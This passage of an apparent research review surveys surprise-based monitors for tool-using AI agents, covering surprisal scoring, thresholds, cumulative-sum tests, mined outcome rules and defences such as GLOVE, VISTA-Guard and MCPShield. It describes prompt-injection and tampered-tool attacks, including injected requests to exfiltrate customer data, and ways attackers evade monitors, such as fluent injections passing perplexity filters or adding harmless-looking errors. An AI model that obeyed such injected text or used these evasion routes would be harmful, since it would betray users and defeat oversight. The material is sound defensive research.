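Here $P_j(v)$ is the probability the model assigns to token $v$ at position $j$. Subtracting the entropy from the surprisal gives the excess surprise, $e_j = s_j - H_j$. If ten digits are equally likely, any of them has a surprisal of 2.30 nats, the entropy is also 2.30, and the excess is zero. If the model is almost certain of one digit and a different one appears, the entropy is near zero and almost all of the surprisal remains. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), a study of how language models react to their own text, similarly distinguishes tokens that are about as surprising as expected from those that are excessively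 surprising.

*Graph Enhanced Trajectory Anomaly Detection* (2025), which detects anomalies in movement data, uses entropy as a weight instead. An improbable event counts for more when the model was confident than when several outcomes were plausible.

Either correction should reduce false alarms from links and serial numbers, but neither helps with the first reading of the price, because both digits fall within the model's uncertainty. Both corrections require the model's full distribution at every position, so they are most practical with a model that the operator runs directly.

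### Comparing complete predictions

If token probabilities are unavailable, the world model can write out several predictions, $\hat{o}_t^{(1)}$ to $\hat{o}_t^{(K)}$, and the monitor can average their distances from the real reply:

$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(\hat{o}_t^{(k)}, o_t\big)$$

The distance $d$ might be the share of words that differ, or the gap between two numerical summaries of the texts. Sampling several predictions shows which parts the model predicts consistently. If all five predictions show a refund of $38 and the tool reports $380, the disagreement matters, whereas a sixth price is no cause for concern when the five predictions already contain five different prices. This method requires generating $K$ replies for every tool call.

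Predicting numbers instead of text takes much less computation. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that turns each step of a run into a list of 43 to 60 numbers summarising the step's text, the agent's uncertainty about its own words, the action taken and any errors. Several small networks, trained only on healthy runs, predict the next list. The monitor divides the prediction error for each number by that number's usual error, squares the result, keeps the largest value from each network and averages these values to get a score. It takes about 200 microseconds per step. But the numbers describe the agent's behaviour as well as the tools' replies, so a high score may mean that either has become unusual.

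When replies have a known structure, a monitor can compare them field by field:

$$F = \sum_f w_f \, d_f\big(\hat{o}_{t,f}, o_{t,f}\big)$$

Each field $f$ has its own comparison $d_f$ and weight $w_f$. Both can depend on whether the field's content is deterministic, pre-existing or generated at runtime. For `get_order`, the order number must match exactly, the price may vary until the session has established it, and the timestamp can have a weight of zero. Outcome contracts check fields against fixed rules instead of a fresh prediction.

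The world model can make this comparison easier by predicting the fields explicitly. *MLE-World* (2026), which predicts the results of machine-learning programs before they run, adds three structured fields to the predicted terminal output. One gives the type of error, if any, so that a reader doesn't have to infer from free text whether the program crashed.

Surprisal can also be calculated for each field. *X-SPUR* (Kim and Jeong, 2026) does this for messages on a car's internal network, using a model trained only on harmless traffic. When an attacker flooded the network through a port that never appeared in that traffic, the port field had a surprisal of nearly 12, while the address fields remained normal. The hardest attack to detect inserted false video frames. The best clue was a changed timestamp, but that timestamp was very hard to predict even in harmless traffic, so the attack barely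 raised its surprisal. The finished system missed 15.8% of the windows containing this attack and almost none of those containing the other four kinds. The changed price poses the same problem on a first reading.

Finally, a *judge model* can assess whether the difference between the predicted and actual replies matters. It can recognise that "delivered" and "handed to the customer" mean the same thing, which a comparison of words would miss. But it requires another model call at each step, and its input includes whatever an attacker has written. Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge of agent runs, though without predicted replies for comparison. It flagged 54.8% of failures and 5.2% of healthy cases. It caught all 21 cases where the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those where corrupted content had entered the agent's context, which is the more relevant figure for a monitor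 of environment feedback.

| Score | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal | Probabilities for the tokens that arrived | A long reply dilutes a short change |
| Highest window | The same, plus a window length | Links and code score high naturally |
| Surprisal minus entropy | The full distribution at each position | No help with values the model could not know |
| Distance from samples | Several written predictions | Cost rises with every sample |
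| Field-by-field comparison | A known structure and a rule for each field | Little use on free text |
| Judge model | Both texts and another model call | The judge can overlook or obey what it reads |

### Setting a threshold on clean runs

No score has a natural point at which an alarm should sound. The usual solution is to run the agent on tasks known to be clean, record the highest score in each run, and set the threshold $\theta$ so that only a chosen share $\beta$ of the runs exceed it. In Dubey's notation,

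$$\theta = Q_{1-\beta}\big(\{\max_t s_t : \text{healthy runs}\}\big)$$

where $s_t$ is now the score at step $t$ and $Q_{1-\beta}$ is the value below which a share $1-\beta$ of the runs fall. With 200 clean runs and $\beta = 0.05$, about ten runs would raise a false alarm. Using the highest score in each run allows for the way false alarms add up over many replies.

A single threshold works badly if some tools are much harder to predict than others. A search result may look alarming by the standards of an order record. Kim and Jeong faced this problem with different message types and standardised each score against harmless traffic of the same type $p$:

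$$z = \frac{S - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

Here $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation for that type. Before standardising, Kim and Jeong averaged the surprise of the most surprising 5% of tokens in each window of up to ten messages, then smoothed the result over neighbouring windows. They also treated unusually low scores as suspicious, which would help catch a tool that keeps returning the same stale reply. The smoothed score ranked a random attack window above a random harmless one with probability 0.9907, and standardising raised this to 0.9986. At the final threshold, 0.81% of harmless windows raised an alarm. Kim and Jeong picked that threshold using labelled attacks from the test set, which an operator would not have.

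A threshold can also stop working when the system changes. Dubey calibrated a monitor on runs by one language model, then used it on another model that performed the same tasks with the same tools. It raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs, and the probability that it ranked a failure above a healthy run was 0.527, barely better than chance. After recalibration on the new model's healthy runs, that probability rose to 0.885. A company that switches models will therefore probably need to collect new healthy runs before it can trust the alarm again. On a public collection of agent runs, the monitor ranked failures reasonably well (0.745), but at a 5% false-alarm limit it detected only 4.8% of them.

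### Adding up surprise over several steps

Some faults make every reply slightly odd and none of them extreme. The cumulative-sum test, which Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, adds up small deviations until they become significant. Dubey's version is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa), \qquad C_0 = 0$$

where $z_t$ is the standardised surprise at step $t$ and $\kappa$ is an allowance for normal variation. The sum rises when surprise exceeds the allowance and falls when it doesn't, but it never drops below zero, so a long quiet period can't build up credit that hides a later fault.

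Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the allowance is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 3.5. If four replies in a row each score 1.5, the sum goes 1, 2, 3, 4, and the alarm sounds at the fourth reply. A monitor that flagged only single scores above 3 would not have raised an alarm. If one score of 3 is followed by scores of zero, the sum rises to 2.5 and then falls by 0.5 per reply until it reaches zero, with no alarm.

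The ideal form of the test replaces each $z_t - \kappa$ with the logarithm of the observation's likelihood after a change divided by its likelihood before the change. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses the test to decide when a model can stop reasoning, gives the theoretical guarantee for this form. A threshold of $\log \gamma$ makes the average wait for a false alarm at least $\gamma$ steps, and for large thresholds the worst-case delay in detecting a real change is close to the minimum possible. For example, a threshold of about 6.9 gives an average wait of at least 1,000 steps. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection.

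The classical theory assumes independent observations, but an agent's steps depend on one another. Designing the test also requires a reasonable idea of what the fault will look like, because the sum keeps falling back towards zero if the average surprise after a fault stays below the allowance. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which applies the test to an agent's stored memories, cites earlier work showing that a badly specified test can take longer to detect a fault than the time between its false alarms.

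Accumulating evidence can help a lot when there is enough of it. In the car-network study, Kim and Jeong replaced each window's score with an average over 63 neighbouring windows, and the share of missed windows in the false-video attack fell from 97% to 16%. However, a live monitor would have to wait for half of those neighbours, because they come later in the traffic. Many agent runs also contain far fewer than 63 steps.

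In Dubey's tests on 1,002 runs with a planted failure, accumulation helped more when the run continued longer after the failure began. The accumulating monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than that of a simpler monitor without accumulation when the run continued for at least nine steps, but only 9 points higher when it continued for three or fewer. In the public collection, 61% of failures ended within three steps, and only 6.9% lasted nine or more. Slow drift remained difficult to detect even with accumulation, and a false but plausible value was impossible to detect without an outside reference.

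Improving the score can also reduce detection delay more than accumulating scores over time. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used a learned cumulative-sum test to find where a model starts making things up. In the cases it caught, the test took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the onset, compared with 31 for a simple per-token score at the same false-alarm rate. A more flexible score without accumulation took 18, so accumulation accounted for only about a quarter of the improvement.

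*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes running the same test along the tokens of a single reply to find where planted text begins, and also looking for spikes in perplexity. Munirathinam has not yet built or tested this.

### GLOVE: surprise that must persist

A monitor can also avoid reacting to a single glitch by requiring the same surprise to recur. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) uses this rule to keep an agent's memory up to date. The agent stores each experience as a record $(s, a, s')$, which means that action $a$ in state $s$ led to outcome $s'$. A shop's agent might have many records in which cancelling a pending order returned "cancelled". If the shop then adds an approval step, those records become misleading.

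After every action, GLOVE looks for earlier records with the same action and an equivalent state. If there are none, the situation is new and no test takes place. Otherwise GLOVE calculates how often each outcome occurred in those records, written $\hat{Q}(s' \mid s, a)$. The new outcome is surprising if

$$\hat{Q}(s' \mid s, a) < \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance for rare outcomes. Here the agent's own records serve as the world model, so GLOVE needs neither a trained predictor nor token probabilities.

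For each pair of state and action, GLOVE counts how many times in a row the outcome has been surprising. An expected outcome resets the count to zero. GLOVE begins active probing only when the count reaches a persistence threshold. To probe, it repeats the action $\alpha$ times from the same state and records what happens. It then replaces the contradicted records with the fresh outcomes.

Repeating a cancellation or a refund could do harm, so Yin and Du use a slower procedure for such actions. It hides the contradicted records from the agent, marks the case as pending, and waits for similar situations to arise naturally. In a grid game where the agent must avoid holes in the ice, performance with this procedure recovered at episodes 32 and 54 after two changes, compared with episodes 26 and 45 when GLOVE could repeat actions.

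#### What the detection bound guarantees

Yin and Du prove a bound on how far the recorded frequency of an outcome can be from its true probability $Q$. With $n$ matching records, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\big|\hat{Q}(s' \mid s, a) - Q(s' \mid s, a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 20 records and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 0.30. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the guarantee therefore covers only outcomes whose true probability is at least 35%. These have at most a 5% chance of looking surprising. A legitimate reply that occurs one time in ten is not covered. Shrinking the margin to 0.05 would take about 740 records of the same action in the same state.

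This bound, which Yin and Du call a detection bound, limits false alarms on common outcomes but not the time GLOVE takes to notice a real change. It also requires local stationarity, meaning that the environment's responses follow one fixed distribution while the records accumulate. Each record must be an independent draw from that distribution. A shop whose replies depend on stock levels or the time of day would not meet this condition unless the state included those details.

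A similar formula gives the number of probes needed. One probe is enough if an action always has the same result, but more are needed when results vary. For example, estimating the probabilities of three possible outcomes to within a total error of 0.2, with 95% confidence, would take 254 probes.

#### Results in changed environments

In the main experiments, agents built up memories in an environment and kept working in it after Yin and Du changed it. In one of these environments, a simulated online store called WebShop, pressing "Buy Now" led to an advertising page with several buttons. Only one button completed the purchase, and each change made a different button the correct one. A GPT-4o agent with a basic memory succeeded in 85% of its 20 rounds before the changes and in none after either change. With GLOVE, it succeeded in 85% before the changes, 85% after the first and 95% after the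 second. In the ice game, the basic agent also fell from 85% to zero after both changes, while the agent with GLOVE went from 80% to 75% and then back to 80%.

Yin and Du repeated part of the ice-game experiment ten times with another model, Qwen3-30B. After the second change, success averaged zero without GLOVE and 75% with it. They also compared GLOVE with simpler ways of updating memory, such as keeping only the latest outcome. With 310 interactions each in the changed environments, GLOVE succeeded 31 times and the best alternative 18 times. The simpler methods often got stuck. For example, after the first change, an agent learned that moving down led into a hole, and it kept avoiding that move after the second change had made it safe. The version that kept only the latest outcome never tried moving down in 381 actions. An ordinary surprise check has the same limitation, because it can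 only test predictions about actions the agent takes.

Some changes affected only the reward, not the visible outcome. In WebShop, for instance, the correct reading of "warm color" switched from yellow to red. GLOVE handled these changes by comparing rewards as well, and raised the basic GPT-4o agent's score from 75 to 93.8. With Qwen3-30B, however, GLOVE made almost no difference to the agent's performance under such changes in either environment.

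GLOVE did most of its probing after changes. For one WebShop agent, it raised total interactions from 116 to 118 before any change, from 128 to 254 after the first, and from 136 to 419 after the second. The definition of an equivalent state had an even larger effect. When matching ignored product attributes such as colour and size, GLOVE took nearly 39 extra verification steps per episode. Including just the colour reduced this to about 1.5 and also improved the agent's average reward. Anyone building a monitor for tool calls would also have to decide which past calls count as comparable.

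GLOVE addresses environments that change, and none of these experiments included an attacker. They measured task success, not the share of changes detected. Like any system that learns from mismatches, GLOVE risks replacing accurate records with false ones if a tool consistently returns the same false result, because the probes will return that result too.

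## Can surprise reveal tools that fail silently or have been tampered with?

In tests, simple checks on tool results catch most accidental faults that break a pattern found in all earlier clean results. Deliberate tampering is harder to catch because an attacker can keep the results within that pattern. The strongest defences against hostile tools therefore combine surprise with other evidence, such as the agent's next action or the files a tool opens.

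### Mining rules from clean runs

The outcome contracts of Panthi and Abdelfattah predict properties of a reply instead of its text. A program learns them from recordings of runs in which every tool worked. For each tool, it notes which fields always appear and what type of value each one holds. It then looks for five further kinds of rule:

| Rule | Evidence required | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
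| Echoed field | At least 2 calls, with the reply repeating the argument every time | A request for order 4417 returns order 4417 |
| Positive number | At least 3 values, all above zero | An item's price |
| Allowed category | At least 4 values, with no more than 8 different ones | An order's status |
| Linear relation | At least 4 pairs of values that fit $y = \alpha x + \beta$ | The payment equals the total price of the items |
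| Date order | At least 2 pairs of dates, always in the same order | The order date is no later than the delivery date |

One exception in the recordings is enough to reject a rule. While the agent runs, ordinary code checks each reply against the rules, without calling a model.

Panthi and Abdelfattah mined 15,041 rules from 400 clean workflows in under two seconds. They divided the workflows into five groups so the rules applied to a task never came from a recording of that task. On the harder tasks, the rules flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of correct results. An earlier version that checked replies only against the published schema flagged 55% of faults and 18% of correct results.

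If `get_order` returns the customer's toaster order instead of order 4417, the echo rule catches the error as long as the record shows its own order number. The linear relation catches the kettle's false $78 price unless the attacker also changes the payment, and it works even on a first reading, when surprisal is little help. But no rule catches a delivered order marked as lost, because both statuses are allowed.

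The 1.39% false-alarm rate applies to each tool result, so false alarms add up over a run. In a separate test, 14 of 114 clean runs had at least one false alarm.

### Do the warnings help agents finish?

The tasks came from ToolMaze, the benchmark in *When Tools Fail*. It has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks. Each fault either produces an error message or is silent, and either disappears on retry or is permanent. To recover, an agent has to retry, find another route, or stop and report the problem if there is none.

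Agents recover much less often from silent faults than from faults that produce an error message. Even with a prompt warning them that tools might fail, the nine models tested recovered from an average of 81% of temporary faults that produced an error message, but only about 28% of silent ones. For permanent faults, the figures were 38% and about 18%. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when all tools worked and about 6% when one failed silently. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size came with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in ordinary task completion, but only 4.9 points in recovery.

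Panthi and Abdelfattah tested four models from two companies on 80 of the harder tasks, each with a silent fault. The prompt already told the agents to look for implausible results. When a tool's reply broke a rule, the monitor passed it on to the agent with a note naming the rule and listing tools that might help. Completion rose from 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) to 90 (28.1%). The monitor turned 62 failures into successes and 7 successes into failures. A fifth model, from a third company, improved from 5 to 20 completions out of 80. Most runs still failed, so a warning often wasn't enough for the agent to work out a new plan.

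They also compared the monitor with a second language model that reviewed each proposed call before it ran. Across 160 runs, agents completed 29 tasks without help, 35 with the reviewer and 53 with the monitor. The reviewer increased the cost of runs by 498%, while the monitor increased it by 7%. The reviewer was adapted from an existing system, and a better-tuned one might have done better.

The second set of tests used 50 tasks from τ-bench, a simulated shop in which agents handle customers' requests, and two types of fault. The monitor raised the completion rate by 14.0 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 12.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most of the improvement came from one type of fault. When an order had a status that the shop doesn't use, the monitor raised V4 Flash's completions from 6 to 20 out of 50. When the payment no longer matched the total price, V4 Flash completed 35 of 50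 with or without the monitor. Panthi and Abdelfattah chose faults that their rules could express, so the shop experiment measures whether a warning is useful, not how many faults a monitor would find.

### The list of alternatives did most of the work

The note contains both a diagnosis and a list of tools, and further experiments separated their effects. In one, Panthi and Abdelfattah attached a general warning to every tool result, including correct ones. The warning alone made little difference, as agents completed 30 of 114 runs with it and 29 without it. They completed 43 with both the warning and the list.

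Naming the broken rule made no measurable difference. When both notes included the list, agents completed 40 of 114 runs if the note named the rule and 43 if it warned only that the result might be unreliable. The position of the warning also seemed to matter little. In another experiment, agents completed 26 runs without a warning, 33 with one on the faulty result, and 32 when the monitor attached the warning to the next result that passed the check instead. These comparisons were too small to rule out differences of less than about 18 points.

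The gain in completion is therefore weak evidence that detecting surprise helps. On these tasks, agents seem to have benefited more from a reminder that other tools existed than from knowing which reply was wrong. Detection did limit warnings to between 80 and 91 per model, instead of about 600. Its accuracy would matter far more if each alarm stopped the agent.

Warnings can also cause an agent to fail when nothing is wrong. Of the 114 runs without faults, five failed that would have succeeded without the monitor, and five succeeded that would have failed. If the true effects lie at the pessimistic end of the measured ranges, the monitor helps overall only when at least 32% of runs contain a fault.

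### Faults outside the rules

A fairer test of detection uses faults chosen by someone who doesn't know the detection rules. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes silent failures in a personal-assistant agent that has run continuously since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs. Its operators had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks, but people reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures.

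Panthi and Abdelfattah added eight types of fault based on these incidents to their ToolMaze tasks. The faults' author had not seen the rules. Detection fell to about 46%. With V4 Flash, the monitor caught 25 of 30 faults that affected structured values, but only 6 of 27 hidden inside plausible text. The pattern was the same for both models tested:

| Fault | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Values shifted into the wrong fields | 8 of 10 |
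| An error page returned as content | 3 of 10 |
| One reference number swapped for another | 1 of 9 |
| Text cut off partway | 0 of 8 |

Surprisal might cover part of this gap, since it consistently rose in the previous section's retail experiment when tools returned error messages instead of records. A monitor could check numbers and categories with rules, and free text with a language model's probabilities.

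The warnings did not improve completion here, partly because about two thirds of the runs succeeded despite the fault. But of the 122 runs without the monitor in which a false value could be traced, 27 passed it to a later tool call or the final answer, and the benchmark still counted 17 of those 27 as successes.

Panthi and Abdelfattah also ran the detector on recorded replies from 427 public tools, with no planted faults. It flagged 0.80% of the replies they had held back for testing. Some were real silent failures, such as an "invalid ident" error that a flight service returned inside a response marked as successful. About 62% of the flags concerned a field that had never appeared before, which is often harmless. They did not check every flag to see whether the tool had failed.

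They explicitly exclude hostile tools from the study, and an attacker who knows the rules could keep false replies within them.

### A correct reply to an altered request

An attacker can also alter the agent's request rather than the tool's reply. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) intercepted an agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with another valid value, for example changing London to Manchester. The weather tool then returned the correct weather for Manchester.

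Gurram's monitor includes a layer that stops a run at its second tool error. This layer fired in 3.2% of 374 runs with an altered tool-call argument and in 3.5% of runs on the same tasks without the change. The altered calls executed normally, so they produced no extra errors to count.

Across 1,085 pairs of runs by seven models, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. When the agent's calls ran without errors, that share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Agents rarely repeated the call with the right argument.

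This result counts against monitors that check only for errors, but it doesn't test a surprise check. A world model that predicts from the agent's original call would predict a report for London, so a report naming Manchester should be surprising. The monitor would need the original call, because the reply matches the altered one. Gurram suggests a related check that compares the executed arguments with the user's request. In a replay, this check separated altered runs from clean ones, though partly because of how the experiment was set up.

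### Tools that become harmful on the final call

Yan and colleagues' benchmark, TRUST-BENCH, tests the attack described earlier, in which a tool turns harmful only after several normal calls. They adapted tasks from five existing benchmarks to make 1,970 episodes. In each episode, an agent tries the tool three times, first to get an ordinary response, then to check identifiers and checksums, and finally to test consistency in an isolated sandbox. The agent then proposes a final call, which a defence must accept or reject.

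Each harmful final call has a harmless counterpart for the same task, so a defence can't succeed by treating a particular tool or task as suspect. For the search tool mentioned earlier, the harmless call leaves cross-checking and citations on and doesn't export data.

#### How the mismatch enters the decision

Their defence, VISTA-Guard, compares expected and actual feedback in two ways. It counts the trials with a mismatch score of at least 0.55, and it counts how often the tool returns an object whose identifier differs from the expected one. The benchmark's records already contain the scores and the expected identifiers, so VISTA-Guard doesn't need a world model to predict the replies.

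It combines these counts with three others to estimate the risk from the trials:

$$\text{state risk} = 0.20 + 0.10\,c_{\text{trig}} + 0.55\,c_{\text{probe}} + 0.15\,c_{\text{mis}} - 0.25\,c_{\text{id}} - 0.30\,c_{\text{warn}}$$

Here $c_{\text{mis}}$ is the number of high mismatch scores and $c_{\text{id}}$ is the number of wrong identifiers. The other terms count trials in which the tool showed a triggered state, trials in which a probe detected something suspicious, and warnings from the tool. VISTA-Guard limits the result to the range 0 to 1.

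A high mismatch score raises the risk, but a wrong identifier or a warning unexpectedly lowers it. Yan and colleagues based these rules on patterns in the training data, where harmless tools had occasional glitches, such as a dropped connection, whereas some malicious tools looked "too clean". A monitor that raised an alarm at every irregularity could therefore flag the wrong tools. An attacker could also exploit this pattern by adding a few harmless-looking errors. The pattern does not always hold, however. In one of the paper's examples, the malicious tool gave two checksum warnings before the harmful call.

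A language model trained on labelled episodes takes the state risk, the separate counts and a summary of the final call as input, then estimates the probability that the call is harmful. VISTA-Guard is therefore a trained risk classifier that uses surprise as one of its inputs.

#### Results

Yan and colleagues score defences with a metric called GuardedJoint. If $A$ is the percentage of harmful calls accepted and $R$ the percentage of harmless calls rejected, then

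$$G = \max(0,\; 100 - 2A - 1.5R)$$

A defence that accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. So does one that blocks every harmful call but also rejects two thirds of the harmless ones.

| Defence | Harmful calls accepted | Harmless calls rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard with Mistral 7B | 4.2% | 5.0% | 84.2 |
| VISTA-Guard with Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 18.8% | 62.6 |
| Word-frequency classifier, same input | 9.1% | 17.7% | 55.2 |
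| GPT-5.4 as an untrained judge | 22.2% | 80.4% | 0 |
| An earlier language-model judge | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| VISTA-Guard with Mistral 7B, unseen tools | 2.4% | 25.5% | 56.9 |
| Word-frequency classifier, unseen tools | 1.6% | 31.0% | 50.3 |

Both judges scored zero, GPT-5.4 because it rejected most harmless calls and the earlier judge because it accepted every harmful one. Neither was trained on these attacks, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of training.

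The unseen tools came from two other benchmarks, with 9,216 episodes. VISTA-Guard still blocked nearly all the harmful calls, but it also rejected a quarter of the harmless ones. Its lead over the much simpler word-frequency classifier shrank from 29 points to less than 7. With each of the other five language models tested, VISTA-Guard scored lower than the classifier on unseen tools. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks are simpler than fully hidden triggers in deployed systems.

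#### How much does the mismatch contribute?

Yan and colleagues retrained the Llama version with different inputs to find out which information mattered. The score fell from 62.6 to 50.7 when the model received the trials as raw text, and to 42.1 without the state risk. With only the trial results, it scored 22.6. With only the final call, it rejected 89% of harmless calls and scored zero. The trials therefore contain useful evidence, but the model also needs information about what the agent is about to do.

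None of these tests removes only the mismatch scores or only the identifiers. The state risk combines five counts, with the most weight on the probes' detections. The scores also varied widely between test groups, with standard deviations of nearly 30 points for the raw-text version and the version without the state risk.

Yan and colleagues also trained a random forest, a standard classifier, on simple numerical features of the episodes. The length and number of the final call's parameters accounted for 84% of total feature importance, while mismatches, wrong identifiers and warnings contributed almost nothing. Yan and colleagues conclude that the trial results are useful only to a model that reads them in context. The result may also mean that harmful and harmless calls in the benchmark differ in superficial ways that a real attacker could avoid.

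In another experiment, GPT-5.4 saw only the trial results in 170 episodes with unfamiliar tools. After one or two trials, it accepted every final call. After three, it blocked 56% of the harmful calls and rejected 29% of the harmless ones. Its score peaked at 38.2 after six trials. More interaction can expose some malicious tools, but each extra trial takes time and gives the tool another opportunity to act.

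### Comparing a tool with its own description

An agent can also base its expectations on the tool's published description. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for MCP servers, the programs that provide tools through the Model Context Protocol. Its defence has three stages.

MCPShield tests a server before the agent uses it. A language model reads each tool's description, writes test calls that contain no real user data, and judges whether each result fits the description. If too many results don't fit, MCPShield rejects the server.

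While the agent uses a tool, MCPShield runs the server in a sandbox and records its side effects, such as files it opens and network connections it makes. A monitor that compares only predicted and actual replies would miss a malicious tool that returns exactly the expected weather report while copying a private file.

After the first five calls, MCPShield periodically compares recent behaviour with those five and rates the change from 1 to 5. It instructs the model not to treat a change as malicious by itself, and to give a high rating only if the behaviour conflicts with the description or has risky side effects.

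Zhou and colleagues tested the system with six language models and 76 malicious servers. On average, agents avoided harm in 10.05% of cases without it and 95.30% with it. The test calls alone caught most attacks in several test sets, but they did much worse against "rug pulls", in which a server behaves well at first and is later replaced by a malicious version. The table shows the percentage of rug pulls that each stage caught and the percentage of harmless servers that MCPShield wrongly flagged.

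| Model | Test calls | Sandbox | Later comparison | Harmless servers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55.0% | 35.0% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.6% | 54.2% | 26.7% | 3.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 2.4% | 58.3% | 17.9% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 33.8% | 46.3% | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax M2 | 22.4% | 43.6% | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 23.8% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 29.4% |

For five of the six models, the sandbox caught more rug pulls than either of the other stages. The sandbox works best when the operator runs the server locally, because the protocol doesn't reveal what a remote server does. A company that uses someone else's server would have to rely mainly on the other two stages, the test calls and the check for changes in the replies.

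## Can surprise reveal a prompt injection in a tool's output?

A surprise check might catch a prompt injection if the injected text is improbable given the tool call. For example, a reply to `get_order` should contain order details, so a sentence telling the assistant to email the customer's address to a stranger would be unexpected. This approach is plausible for short fields such as a price or a status, but much weaker for emails, reviews and web pages, where almost any text can appear. No published study seems to have tested it with a language world model, so the evidence comes from simpler filters and from defences that use expectations in other ways.

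### How much room a field leaves

Injected instructions are easier to detect in fields whose normal contents vary little. The status in an order record takes one of a few values, so an instruction there breaks an outcome contract, and ordinary code can reject it without measuring surprise. Product names vary more, but a thirty-word name that addresses the assistant is still odd. Delivery notes are harder because many legitimate ones are instructions to the courier, such as "leave with the neighbour". An email can contain nearly anything, including a polite request to forward a document, so an injected request may not stand out.

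In a hypothetical example, if one product name in 1,000 contained a request of any kind, the appearance of a request would have a surprisal of 6.9 nats. If a third of emails contained one, the surprisal would be only 1.1 nats, whether the request came from an attacker or a colleague. For emails, the monitor therefore has to use the surprisal of the request's content, which is much harder to predict than its presence.

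### Perplexity filters miss fluent injections

The closest direct evidence comes from perplexity filters, which score a text without taking the tool call into account. Google DeepMind's researchers tested one in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, using emails with planted text meant to make the agent send out the user's passport number. Two of the methods for generating this text, Actor Critic and TAP, wrote instructions in ordinary language. The third, Beam Search, added a string of unrelated words and fragments.

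With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of harmless emails, the filter caught 75% of the Beam Search texts aimed at Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% of those aimed at Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the fluent texts against either model. Scoring windows of 20 tokens instead of the whole text raised detection of Beam Search texts to about 90%, but shorter windows can't help much if the planted sentence contains no improbable words.

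The researchers then let the attacks adapt to the filter, this time against Gemini 2.0. Actor Critic succeeded in 75.0% of cases, Beam Search in 68.0% and TAP in 62.4%. Even Beam Search, which produces unreadable strings, usually found one that passed the filter and worked.

Newer tests are also discouraging. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, 2026) tested a perplexity filter on the descriptions that tell an agent what each tool does. With its threshold set on 63 harmless descriptions, the filter passed another 63 harmless ones but missed all 377 that contained planted instructions. *ToolTweak* (2025) studied descriptions written to make agents choose an attacker's tool. These had lower average perplexity than honest descriptions, and the two groups' scores overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could separate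 them.

The same pattern appears with user prompts. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity detector on 3,000 records at five thresholds. The detector flagged none of them at any threshold, although 346 were successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules). A fluent injection may also lack the perplexity spikes that Munirathinam proposes to look for.

### Why these failures don't settle the question

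A perplexity filter uses $P(o_t)$, the probability of the reply alone, while a surprise check uses $P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$. The logarithm of their ratio shows how much the context helped:

$$\log \frac{P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)}{P(o_t)}$$

Suppose one delivery note asks the courier to leave the parcel with a neighbour, and another asks the assistant to email the customer's address to a stranger. Both are good English, so a model that sees only the text might give each a mean surprisal of 2.5 nats per token. If the model also sees the tool call and some earlier orders, the first might fall to 1.5 nats and the second only to 2.4. A surprise check could use that difference to distinguish the notes, which a perplexity filter would treat alike. These numbers are also invented, and nobody knows how large the real difference is.

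*Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) addresses a related problem in detecting AI-written text. It estimates how probable a passage is as an assistant's answer, but that probability alone discriminates poorly because common words and fluent phrases are probable in any context. The method therefore subtracts a score for how predictable the passage is without the assistant context. A monitor could make the same correction to tell whether a sentence is likely because it belongs in an order record or just because it is ordinary English. Xu and colleagues used a similar subtraction in their retail experiment, but they tested false values and error messages, not planted instructions.

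World models could estimate how probable a reply is given the tool call, but *Qwen-AgentWorld* and Long and colleagues scored predictions only against genuine replies. The missing experiment would compare these predictions with real replies that contain an injection.

Data for testing this already exist. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks without using a language model, once in a clean environment and once with attack text in places where an outsider could write. Liu counted a reply as injected if it differed between the two replays. A world model could score the resulting clean and injected versions of each such reply.

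A fair test of whether surprisal reveals injections should compare injected and clean moments matched for position and length, because surprisal tends to change with both. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes a similar problem with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Earlier work reported that such probes ranked a random injected moment above a random clean one with probability 0.93 to 0.98. Simple statistics about the conversation achieved 0.91 to 0.98 under the same kind of evaluation, mostly because injected and clean moments came at different points in the run.

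### Product names compared with emails and code

Liu's own experiments used trained detectors, which learn from examples of attacks and don't predict a tool's reply. The experiments still provide some evidence on whether injections are easier to spot in narrow fields. In τ-bench, the simulated shop and airline, Liu added attack instructions to product names in the catalogue, where an outside seller could plausibly write them. A second benchmark, BIPIA, places instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

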